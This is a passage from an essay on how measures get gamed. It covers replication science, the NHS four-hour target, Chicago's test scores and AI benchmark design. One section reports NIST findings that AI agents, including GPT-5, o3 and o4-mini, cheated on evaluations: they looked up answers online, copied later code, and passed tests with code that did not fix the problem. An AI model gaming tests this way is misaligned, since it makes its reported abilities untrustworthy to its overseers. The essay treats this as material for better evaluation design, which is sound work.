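They could test safer hypotheses, as the sleep researchers did when they stopped looking for new treatments. Scientific careers may already favour this. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), by the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, uses the same kind of model as Smaldino and McElreath. It points out that a supervisor can teach students to continue a safe line of work, but a successful gamble is hard to repeat.

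Researchers could also make their work more likely to replicate by studying larger effects. A comparison of two groups of 100 people each will detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations almost every time, but a difference of 0.2 only about 29% of the time. Both effects may be real, but researchers who want their work to replicate would drop the smaller one, even if it concerned deaths from heart disease and the larger one concerned something trivial.

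The choice of studies to repeat matters just as much. Suppose half the claims in a field have an 80% chance of replicating and half have a 20% chance. A random sample will give a replication rate of about 50%. If the organisers take four fifths of their sample from the stronger half, perhaps because those studies are cheaper to run, the rate will be 68%. SCORE drew its papers at random, but researchers could attempt only those they had the skills, money and interest to repeat. They started on 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the completed ones, and nobody knows whether this selection raised or lowered the replication rate.

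Even an honestly measured replication rate has limits. The Center for Open Science, which promotes more rigorous research practices, notes in *the reforms are working* that a finding can replicate well and still be trivial, or be wrong because researchers misinterpreted the evidence.

### The retraction of a paper on rigour

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* about a six-year project in which four laboratories made new discoveries and repeated one another's work. The laboratories used large samples, shared their materials and preregistered their studies. According to the abstract, reproduced in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), 86% of the replication attempts on 16 new findings succeeded, compared with about 50% in earlier projects. When one laboratory repeated another's work, the effects were on average 97% as large as in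 the original study. Protzko and colleagues concluded that the high replication rate justified confidence in these methods.

The journal retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. The main problem was how the article described the project, not the individual studies. Bak-Coleman and Devezer pointed out in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project had set out to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink. It found no support for this strange idea, and most of those results went into the supplement. The article was about replicability instead. Its authors stated that they had preregistered all the analyses, including those for the project as a whole, but they had not preregistered the replicability analysis.

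The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023), in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, searched the project's files and found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, but neither seemed to describe the main analysis. She also summarised three differences that Bak-Coleman and Devezer saw between this measure and earlier ones: it counted any significant result in the predicted direction, whether or not it was consistent with the original; it included laboratories' replications of their own work; and it counted repeated replications of the same effect. The 86% and 50% figures were therefore not directly comparable. SCORE's rate more than doubled from the strictest definition to the most lenient, so it matters a great deal whether researchers choose the definition before or after seeing the data.

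The authors accepted part of the criticism. In a response quoted by Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*, they said they were "embarrassed by our elementary errors". The journal had invited them to submit a new manuscript, and they planned to correct the inaccuracies and consider the other criticisms in the revision. A critic who had worked on the published rebuttal thought this response understated the problem, because the authors had obscured the study's original purpose as well as making mistakes.

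Hullman later reviewed the case for the journal and supported the retraction. In the comments on her post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), one commenter argued that the journal had held this paper to a higher standard than most, since unjustified causal claims and missing preregistrations are common in published research. Hullman agreed that the paper had received unusual scrutiny but thought this was fair, partly because reviewers had told the authors about some of the central problems years earlier. Another commenter added that the journal had also known about those problems.

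The retraction doesn't show that large samples and preregistration are useless, or that the 16 findings are false. The project had no comparison group of laboratories working in the ordinary way, so it could not have shown that the methods caused the high rate. Co-author Brian Nosek is also executive director of the Center for Open Science. This resembles the position Goodhart described, in which the people who set a target also want to show that they have met it, though it is not evidence of bad faith.

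### Solved problems in mathematics

In mathematics, solving problems can stop being a good measure of understanding even when every solution is correct. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The signatories, who include Terence Tao and Peter Scholze, accepted that AI can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics, but they objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

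In the past, a mathematician who settled a famous question nearly always had to find a new idea first, so a solution was strong evidence that somebody now understood the subject better. Others then explained the idea in lectures and simplified it until it reached textbooks. If an AI system can solve the problem in another way, or faster than anybody can study the solution, the solution is no longer strong evidence that people understand more. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without any cheating by the company or the system.

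The signatories also warned of harm, according to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. They said that companies had rushed out some solutions without taking time to write them up properly, identify the new ideas or cite earlier work. Teachers set problems to build the abilities students will need for research, and the signatories feared that students who get the answers from a machine may not develop those abilities. They added that even a correct new idea from AI needs mathematicians to develop it and connect it with the rest of mathematics.

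By 18 September more than 7,000 people had signed, but not everyone agreed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well". In a reply published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before, for instance when mathematicians accepted computer-assisted proofs. People wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups over decades, and its thousands of pages are more than any one person can fully absorb. Many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret what an AI system produces, and Nguyen did not think this was necessarily a fault.

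Nguyen is right that a proof nobody yet understands can still be valuable. It shows mathematicians which statement is true, and they can study it for ideas. An engineer who only needs to know whether an equation can be trusted may need nothing beyond the answer, and then the answer isn't a proxy for anything. But the number of solved problems is still a poor measure of human understanding. Mathematicians could judge that better by checking whether people can explain the new proofs, teach them and use their methods on other problems. Those checks take years, and a company can announce a solution the day it has one.

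## How much weight a measure that can be gamed should carry

Replication rates, test scores and surgeons' death rates may still be worth using even though people can game them. An editor who stops paying for accurate forecasts ends the gaming but also removes a reason to forecast well. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on how much of a higher score comes from real work and how much the gaming harms other people.

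### A bonus that buys study and gaming

Suppose the newspaper's forecaster can raise her score in two ways. She can study the weather, or she can argue with the clerk about whether a light drizzle counted as rain. If *a* is the amount of study and *g* the amount of arguing, then

score = *a* + *k* × *g*

where *k* is the number of points that each unit of gaming adds. The paper gains *a*, because only study improves the forecasts. Her efforts cost her (*a*² + *g*²)/2, which means that each extra hour of either is more tiresome than the last. The paper pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus of *b* per point.

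She chooses *a* and *g* to make *b*(*a* + *kg*) − (*a*² + *g*²)/2 as large as possible. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

*a* = *b* and *g* = *kb*

so any bonus that makes her study also makes her argue. The paper has to make up for the cost of both, or she would take another job. Its net gain is therefore

*b* − (1 + *k*²)*b*²/2

which is highest when *b* = 1/(1 + *k*²).

| Points per unit of gaming (*k*) | Best bonus | Net gain at the best bonus | Net gain at a bonus of 1 |
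|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −1.50 |

If gaming is impossible, the paper should pay her the full value of her study, a bonus of 1. If a unit of gaming adds as many points as a unit of study, it should pay half that. A full bonus would then be no better than no bonus, because the effort wasted on gaming would cancel out the benefit. Her score rises by *b* through study and by *k*²*b* through gaming, so the formula, 1/(1 + *k*²), gives the share of the rise that comes from study.

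In this model the best bonus is never zero, however easy gaming is. The benefit of a small bonus is proportional to *b*, while the cost of her effort is proportional to *b*², which is much smaller. When *k* is 1, a bonus of 0.1 produces 0.1 units of study at a total cost of 0.01.

The idea goes back to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which notes that an employer whose staff can manipulate a measure should weigh the waste from manipulation against the real work that the reward encourages. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. The model above has distortion but no risk, because luck doesn't affect the score. If luck adds a variance of σ² to the score and the forecaster's aversion to uncertain income is *r*, the best bonus falls further, to 1/(1 + *k*² + *r*σ²).

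The model also assumes that the paper knows *k*, that study and gaming don't compete for the same hours, and that the first hour of each is almost no burden to her. If the first hour of study is a chore and the first argument with the clerk is not, a small bonus will lead her to argue but not to study. The model also leaves out her own interest in the weather, but this matters less. If she would do some study for a flat salary, the best bonus stays the same, as long as it doesn't weaken that interest.

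### When the best weight is zero

Arguing with the clerk wastes time but doesn't hurt readers, whereas calling in sick on doubtful days leaves them without a forecast. Suppose each unit of gaming does harm *h* to readers. The forecaster doesn't bear this harm, so she behaves as before, but the paper's net gain falls by *hkb* and the best bonus becomes

(1 − *hk*)/(1 + *k*²)

With *k* at 1 and *h* at 0.5, the best bonus is a quarter. Raising the bonus slightly produces some extra study and *k* times as much extra gaming, which does *hk* times as much harm as the study does good. Once *hk* is 1 or more, even the smallest bonus does more harm than good, so the best bonus is zero. The argument "people can game it, so don't use it" is therefore right only when gaming is both effective and harmful enough.

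Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the best weight can also be zero when nobody cheats. They considered a builder whose client can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. For a fixed price, the builder will happily work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care, so he follows the client's wishes. If the client offers any bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends all his hours on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without care is worthless, so the client should offer no bonus.

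This is an extreme case, since a tiny bonus wouldn't make a builder with some pride in his work abandon all care. But it explains why many jobs pay a fixed wage even when part of the work is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics said would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. One solution they suggest is to have one teacher cover the basic skills that are tested and another cover everything else. The school could then reward test results without drawing anyone away from untested work.

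### Promising to use a score less

The case for limiting a score's weight is slightly different when the score is used only to find out who is good, not to make people work harder. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study an evaluator who only wants accurate judgements, such as a college that awards scholarships based on how well prepared applicants are.

The college sees each applicant's test score. Coaching can raise the score, and some applicants have much better access to coaching than others. The college's weight, β, is how much it raises its estimate of an applicant's preparation for each extra point of test score. If nothing depended on the test, nobody would get coaching and the right weight would be 1. Once scholarships depend on the test, applicants seek coaching in proportion to β.

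In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, preparation and access to coaching vary equally and are unrelated. The college's average squared error, as a share of the variance in preparation, works out as

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first part is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between applicants. The second part comes from coaching. Coaching grows with β, and the college then multiplies its effect by β when it reads the scores.

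| What the college does | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the test | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Re-estimates the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Uses the weight that was right before anyone got coaching | 1 | 1.00 |

A college that doesn't expect coaching does no better than one that ignores the test. A more careful college would study each year's applicants and adjust the weight until it matched the data, at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik prove that the college would do better with a lower weight. At 0.68 it is already using the scores as well as possible for the current amount of coaching, so lowering the weight slightly loses almost nothing, and applicants coach less, which makes every score more informative.

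A college would find it hard to keep to the lower weight. When applicants expect a weight of 0.59, they get less coaching, and their scores are then reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.74. A college that broke its promise once would reduce its error to about 0.26. But later applicants would expect it to do so again, and the college would drift back to a weight of 0.68. A college that competes with many others may be unable to keep to the lower weight, because it would choose its own students less accurately and have little effect on how much coaching applicants get.

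The result depends on what the college wants. If applicants who benefit from coaching also do better in their degrees, the college may want to detect that benefit too, and the best weight can be above 0.68. The same is true if it wants to encourage applicants to study. The result also depends on applicants having different access to coaching. If everybody gained the same ten points, the college could subtract them.

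### The four-hour target in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the British government told English hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours. It raised the required share to 98% by 2005 and lowered it to 95% in 2010. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target could lose their jobs. By 2011, a hospital that missed it in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what it earned from treating one.

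The reported share of patients spending more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines how hospitals achieved this. Departures peaked just before four hours. Some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials were measuring waits. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them in time. To meet a related target for finding patients a bed, some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

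The figures were also doubtful. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but in a survey only 77% of patients said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but nobody systematically audited the hospitals' figures, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Even so, in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), they wrote that nobody would want to return to the waits patients had faced before.

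### Did the target save lives?

The target's effect on patients' health is hard to measure because the target applied to every hospital in England, which left no comparison group, and there were no systematic records of waits from before it began. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) instead used the peak just before four hours, drawing on records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013.

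They assumed that the target had little effect on patients who left within three hours or stayed well beyond four. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of those patients and used it to estimate how many would have left at each time in between without the target. By this estimate, the target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those who left within four hours but would have stayed longer than that without it.

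Gruber and colleagues then estimated how many of these patients would have died without the target. Patients who wait longer tend to be sicker, so shortening some of their waits to under four hours changes the mix of patients in that group. After adjusting for this, they found that the 30-day death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of 14%. After a year the fall was about 3%.

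The target also distorted doctors' decisions. It raised the chance that a patient would be admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, but Gruber and colleagues found no significant increase in ward procedures or length of stay. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been made to end a patient's recorded wait. They helped to raise the cost of care by about 5%, or $43,000 for each year of life saved if the benefit lasted only a year. That is close to what British health authorities were normally willing to pay.

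Hospitals gamed the target, but patients probably still benefited. When doctors admitted a patient at three hours and fifty minutes to avoid a fine, the patient still left the emergency department sooner. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits had fallen most, but didn't fall more where admissions had risen most. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers say this pattern strongly suggests, but does not prove, that shorter waits were responsible.

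The estimate depends on the assumption that patients who left early because of the target were typical of those who would have stayed past four hours without it. They were similar in age and about as likely to have come by ambulance, but their past health was slightly worse. If they were sicker in other ways too, the true fall in deaths would be larger than the estimate. Falsified times were probably not a serious problem by then, since the pattern of final digits suggested that hospitals had misrecorded less than 1% of waits. But the method can't detect harm to people outside the emergency department, such as those whose operations a hospital cancelled. It also measures only the effect of the deadline's immediate pressure, not the effect of the staff and computer systems that hospitals had added because of the deadline.

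Other evidence mostly supports the target, though less firmly. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, used a separate analysis of English records to argue against abolishing it. Open Forum reports that a comparison of 16 Australian hospitals before and after a four-hour rule found less overcrowding, but could not determine whether fewer patients had died within 30 days. New Zealand introduced a less strict target and invested heavily in new emergency facilities and short-stay units. The Health Research Council of New Zealand reports that fewer patients then left before their care was complete, and that admission rates hardly changed, which suggests that such targets don't inevitably increase admissions.

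### High-stakes tests in Chicago

Chicago's public schools began to attach serious consequences to test scores in 1996–97. If fewer than 15% of a school's pupils reached the national norm in reading, the school went on probation and its staff could lose their jobs. Pupils in three grades needed minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. Both rules used scores from the same exam, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills.

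*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared one city's scores on the Iowa test with their trend before an accountability policy and with scores in other large Midwestern cities. Scores rose sharply by both comparisons, and most in the weakest schools, which were under the most pressure. But the city's scores on a state exam that carried no consequences under the policy did not jump comparably.

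Scores on individual questions help to explain the difference. In mathematics, pupils improved most at computation and number concepts, which the Iowa test emphasised. They improved little, if at all, at estimation, interpreting data and solving multi-step problems. In reading, the largest gains came on questions near the end of the test, probably because more pupils kept trying until they had finished. Cheating by teachers also increased, but it accounted for only a tiny part of the rise in scores.

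Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, where the school could usually leave their scores out, and held more pupils back even in grades where the policy didn't require it. Science and social studies scores rose more slowly than reading and mathematics scores.

These gains were much narrower than the headline scores suggested, but that doesn't prove the policy did more harm than good. Computation is worth learning, and Jacob says any verdict depends on how much one values the tested skills and how far other skills declined. The evidence of harm is stronger for the surgeon report cards in New York and Pennsylvania, where sicker patients did worse after the cards were introduced.

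High-stakes tests have reportedly worked better elsewhere. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, found that Florida's high-stakes and low-stakes scores were strongly correlated, and so were the yearly gains. This is good evidence that the schools with the largest gains on the high-stakes test were the ones improving most, but weaker evidence that the gains were as large as they looked. If every school gained exactly five times as much on the high-stakes test as on the low-stakes one, the gains would still be perfectly correlated.

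### Cheap gaming, harmful gaming and hidden gaming

English hospitals and ambulance services faced several targets at once, and comparing them helps show when a target is worth keeping. One target required ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. A service could meet it by changing a number, and inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times. Emergency departments had a harder task, because the surest way to end a patient's recorded wait was to move the patient. In the model, *k* was high for the ambulance services and lower for the hospitals. Chicago's teachers were somewhere in between, because drilling pupils in computation takes real work, but less than teaching them mathematics in general.

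The harm varied even more. An unnecessary night on a ward costs money and is unpleasant for the patient. In Bristol, an eye department met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Gaming of that kind can easily push *hk* above 1. The best weight is then zero unless somebody changes the measure, for instance by counting follow-up appointments too.

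Gaming is also less of a problem when outsiders can see it. Anybody with the data could see the peak just before four hours, and Jacob could check the gains on the Iowa test against Chicago's state exam. The harm in Bristol didn't appear in the target figures, but it was discovered because the department kept records of clinical incidents. Bevan and Hood point out that when a hospital reports meeting a target, the figure alone can't show whether care is good throughout, whether it got worse where nobody was measuring, or whether somebody made the number up.

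A measure can safely carry more weight if the employer can detect and punish gaming. Suppose *k* and *h* are both 1 in the forecaster's case, so that the best bonus without any checks is zero. If the editor catches her often enough that she pays an average of 0.5 in fines for each unit of gaming, she gains nothing from gaming unless the bonus is above 0.5. The editor can therefore offer a bonus of 0.5, and the forecaster will earn it entirely by studying the weather.

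## Setting standards for scientific and AI evaluation

The editor can fine the forecaster for gaming because everybody knows what a rain forecast is for. People agree much less about what "reasoning" or "research quality" means, so anyone setting a standard for either must first define what the test should measure.

### Saying what a test measures

Psychologists call a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as extroversion, a *construct*. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures the construct its makers say it does. Without it, a score can mislead people even if nobody gamed the test. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that an AI system's score on the AIME would not predict how well it handles larger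 numbers, which language models have struggled with.

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one, and 29 experts reviewed them.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
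| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. Almost half of the definitions covered contested terms such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, such as OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified.

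Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The makers of a benchmark should define what they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else, and choose tasks that represent the whole range. They should admit the limits of any data they reuse and prepare for the answers to leak into training data. They should also report the uncertainty in their results, study the errors, and explain why the benchmark measures what they say it does. A reviewer in Bean, Hafner and colleagues' *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* describes these recommendations as well-known good practice for scientific papers, applied to AI.

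Measuring only one thing is difficult. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a system that solves a problem but misplaces a bracket may score the same as one that can't solve it. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately, or letting the system try again.

Evaluators can also compare tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates this with mathematics benchmarks. If they all measure mathematical reasoning, systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and the link with tests of different abilities should be weaker. But two benchmarks can also give similar results because they contain some of the same questions, just as the sleep laboratories could confirm one another's errors by using the same faulty monitor.

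A developer can get around a requirement to define an ability by choosing the definition after seeing its system's results. If the system is good at algebra and bad at geometry, the developer can define mathematical ability as algebra. This is similar to p-hacking and has a similar remedy, which is to publish the definition before testing any systems. Benchmark makers can also follow the recommendations only superficially. Bean and colleagues therefore ask them to publish a completed checklist with a reason for every item they skipped, so that readers can at least see when a reason is poor.

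### Fixing the conditions

Two developers can test their systems differently even when they use the same benchmark. An AI agent works through a *scaffold*, the software that passes it instructions and gives it tools. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on another benchmark differed by 23 points between two ways of connecting to the same model.

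Scores on simpler tests vary less with the prompt and settings. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that difference was not statistically significant.

Benchmark scores also depend on the computers that run the tests. Anthropic found that as many as 6% of tasks on one agent benchmark failed because of faults in its own infrastructure, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of similar difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 66.8%.

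A five-point lead may come entirely from the set-up, since a developer can tune the scaffold for its own system and run its rivals' systems on a basic one. Using the same scaffold for every system prevents this, but it handicaps systems designed for other tools, and developers can still train their systems to suit the common scaffold. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do. A table that mixes the two kinds of score is almost useless for comparing models.

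Governments have begun to write such rules. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, published a voluntary draft guide to automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks to suit an objective, running them, and reporting the results. A July 2026 best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results. It therefore helps prevent inconsistent set-ups but does little to improve construct validity.

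### Accepting a study before the results

Scientific journals usually see a study's results before deciding whether to publish it, which gives researchers a reason to find something striking. Under a format called Registered Reports, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. Reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers carry out the plan properly. Olszewski and Sandroni's test of whole theories has the same advantage, since the forecaster must commit to a theory before the first day.

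In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

A 96% rate of positive results is implausibly high. Even if every hypothesis were true, the studies would have to detect 96% of real effects, and psychology studies have usually detected a much smaller share. The 44% rate is more plausible. If the studies detected 90% of true effects and 5% of false hypotheses gave positive results by chance, about 46% of the hypotheses were true.

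Nobody assigned researchers to the two formats at random, though. Of the Registered Reports, 41 were replications, and researchers often repeat a study because they doubt it. Only 39% of the replications found support, compared with half of the 30 original studies. Half is still far below 96%, so replications explain only a small part of the gap. Some researchers may also choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they think are risky.

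The Registered Report format does not seem to make research dull. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to assess 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable papers. The reviewers rated the Registered Reports clearly higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. Some of the team worked for the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format, so an independent replication would be welcome.

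A researcher can cheat by running the study first and writing the "plan" around the results. Journals can make this harder by asking for dated raw data. Because acceptance depends on the plan, a researcher who wants a long publication list can also game the format without lying, by proposing well-designed studies of questions that nobody needs answered.

### Process or outcome?

Registered Reports judge the process and deliberately ignore the outcome. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested whether that is wise for forecasters. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for how they reached their forecasts, how accurate the forecasts were, both, or neither.

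In this study, judging forecasters by outcomes improved their forecasts, although earlier research had suggested that it tends to make people's judgement worse. Forecasters who were accountable for their accuracy did better than those who were accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who had to justify their reasoning shared more useful knowledge, and people who read their explanations also became more accurate. Forecasters who were accountable for both made better forecasts than those accountable only for reasoning, and wrote better explanations than those accountable only for accuracy.

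This is a serious objection to abandoning track records and looking only at method. People can follow good rules mechanically, and a bad result is often the first sign that the rules no longer suit the situation. But the tournament was well suited to judging by outcomes, because its questions had definite answers within months and the forecasters had no say in what those answers were. A historian or a cosmologist may wait decades for an equally clear answer, and a police officer can change the recorded outcome by leaving the complaint out of the log.

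A required process is also easier to fake than to follow. A forecaster who has to list three reasons for every forecast can make the forecast by instinct and write the reasons afterwards. Judging her on accuracy as well as process makes this less attractive, because invented reasons don't make her forecasts more accurate.

### Hidden tests and transcript review

The obvious way to address contamination is to keep test questions hidden. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, that tests volunteers' models on data NIST keeps private. It begins with models that handle both images and text, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI has developed a chemistry test with a NIST centre and is withholding the test data. Max Fenkell of Scale said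 that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

Another option is to ask questions that nobody can answer yet, so that no solution can leak. Epoch AI does this with a benchmark of unsolved research problems in mathematics, which it discusses in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. The Fields Medal winners, however, would object to using open problems as a contest.

Hidden tests become less secure with use, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers requires sending the questions there, and the developer could keep them. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Engineers found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they could read them, and the same faults in a secret test might go unnoticed for years. The test's owner would need an independent auditor or would have to periodically retire and publish the questions.

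Agents can also look up answers during the test. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an AI tool to search transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did, from its past evaluations, and people confirmed each case. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* reports that GPT-5 solved Cybench hacking exercises three times, and o3 once, by finding solutions online. In 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 twice copied from later versions of the software, and o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests but would clearly not have fixed the problem. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, and none succeeded.

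These counts are low beside more recent ones, and the tool may have missed some cases. They were still enough to change how CAISI runs its tests. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that coding tests now run entirely offline, while agents in hacking tests can reach only approved sites and install software. It also advises evaluators to:

- remove files that give away the answer;
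- stop agents from editing anything the scoring depends on;
- add checks that the agent doesn't know about;
- state the rules clearly, and enforce them.

CAISI had told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, but it thought it reasonable for them to download and inspect the software. Agents that obeyed the rule were at a disadvantage to those that ignored it, so the test partly measured disobedience. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that, unlike them, it had been giving agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify whether agents should have it.

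NIST recommends using several AI reviewers to read transcripts at scale, letting them flag too much at first and having people check what they flag. The reviewers did better when they were given the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that CAISI has since contributed to a joint paper on such methods with the UK's AISI.

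### How large a penalty?

An audit deters cheating only if being caught costs enough. Suppose cheating gains *G* points if nobody notices. An evaluator audits a share *q* of runs, recognises cheating in a share *d* of those, takes back the points and deducts a further *F*. The cheat expects to gain

(1 − *qd*) × *G* − *qd* × *F*

which is negative only if *F* is more than *G* × (1 − *qd*)/(*qd*). If the evaluator audits one run in ten and recognises 80% of the cheating, the penalty has to be more than 11.5 times the gain. If an AI reviewer reads every run and is equally good at spotting cheating, a quarter of the gain is enough.

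Many evaluators count a run with cheating as an ordinary failure, so *F* is zero. An agent that was going to fail anyway then loses nothing by cheating, like a system that guesses on a test with no penalty for errors. Evaluators can remedy this by scoring cheating below an honest failure, just as tests can score a wrong answer below a blank one.

Large penalties have two drawbacks. Reviewers sometimes accuse honest agents, so a penalty of 11.5 times the gain is hard to justify without a right of appeal. Even a huge penalty also doesn't affect lucky cheats whom nobody catches, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. Auditing more often helps with both problems. For instance, if the evaluator audits every winner, cheats can't count on winning unnoticed. But reviewers can still find only the cheating that shows in the transcript.

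### Several measures, one score

The common suggestion to use several measures, so that nobody can succeed by gaming one, works only if the evaluator doesn't add them together. A weighted sum is again a single metric, in which a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another at a fixed rate.

Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks honestly and could pass more by cheating on the other 30. One evaluator gives 60% of the weight to tasks passed and 40% to runs without cheating. A second evaluator requires at least 95 runs without cheating and ranks the qualifying agents by tasks passed.

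| What the agent does | Tasks passed | Runs without cheating | Weighted score | Meets the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cheats | 70 | 100 | 82 | Yes |
| Cheats 5 times | 75 | 95 | 83 | Yes |
| Cheats 20 times | 90 | 80 | 86 | No |

Each successful cheat adds 0.6 points to the weighted score and subtracts 0.4, so the agent scores highest by cheating as often as it can. The evaluator could reverse this by giving honesty more than half the weight. But if reviewers catch only half of the cheating, the average penalty per cheat is halved, and honesty needs more than two thirds of the weight.

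With a minimum standard, extra tasks can never make up for a sixth cheat. But the first five cheats carry no penalty, so the best strategy is to cheat exactly five times. English hospitals behaved similarly when they discharged so many patients just before the four-hour limit. A minimum also gives nobody a reason to exceed it, so it works better for qualities that people need enough of, such as honesty or safety, than for qualities where more is always useful.

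Requiring a minimum score on each of several tests makes it harder to pass by luck. Suppose the pass mark on each of five independent tests is 70%, and scores vary by chance with a standard error of 2 points. A system whose true score is 67% on every test has about a 7% chance of passing any one of them. With only one test and 20 attempts, it would have a 75% chance of passing at least once. Its chance of passing all five tests in a single attempt is about one in 750,000. However, a good system with a true score of 73% on every test will also miss at least one pass mark 29% of the time.

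According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a NIST draft from August 2026 also proposes that organisations use a set of tests chosen for their own purposes rather than a single one. The draft compares these tests to the events in an athletics contest. But an athletics contest adds up the points at the end, and an organisation that did the same would again be judging its systems by a single score.

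### Why people adopted numbers

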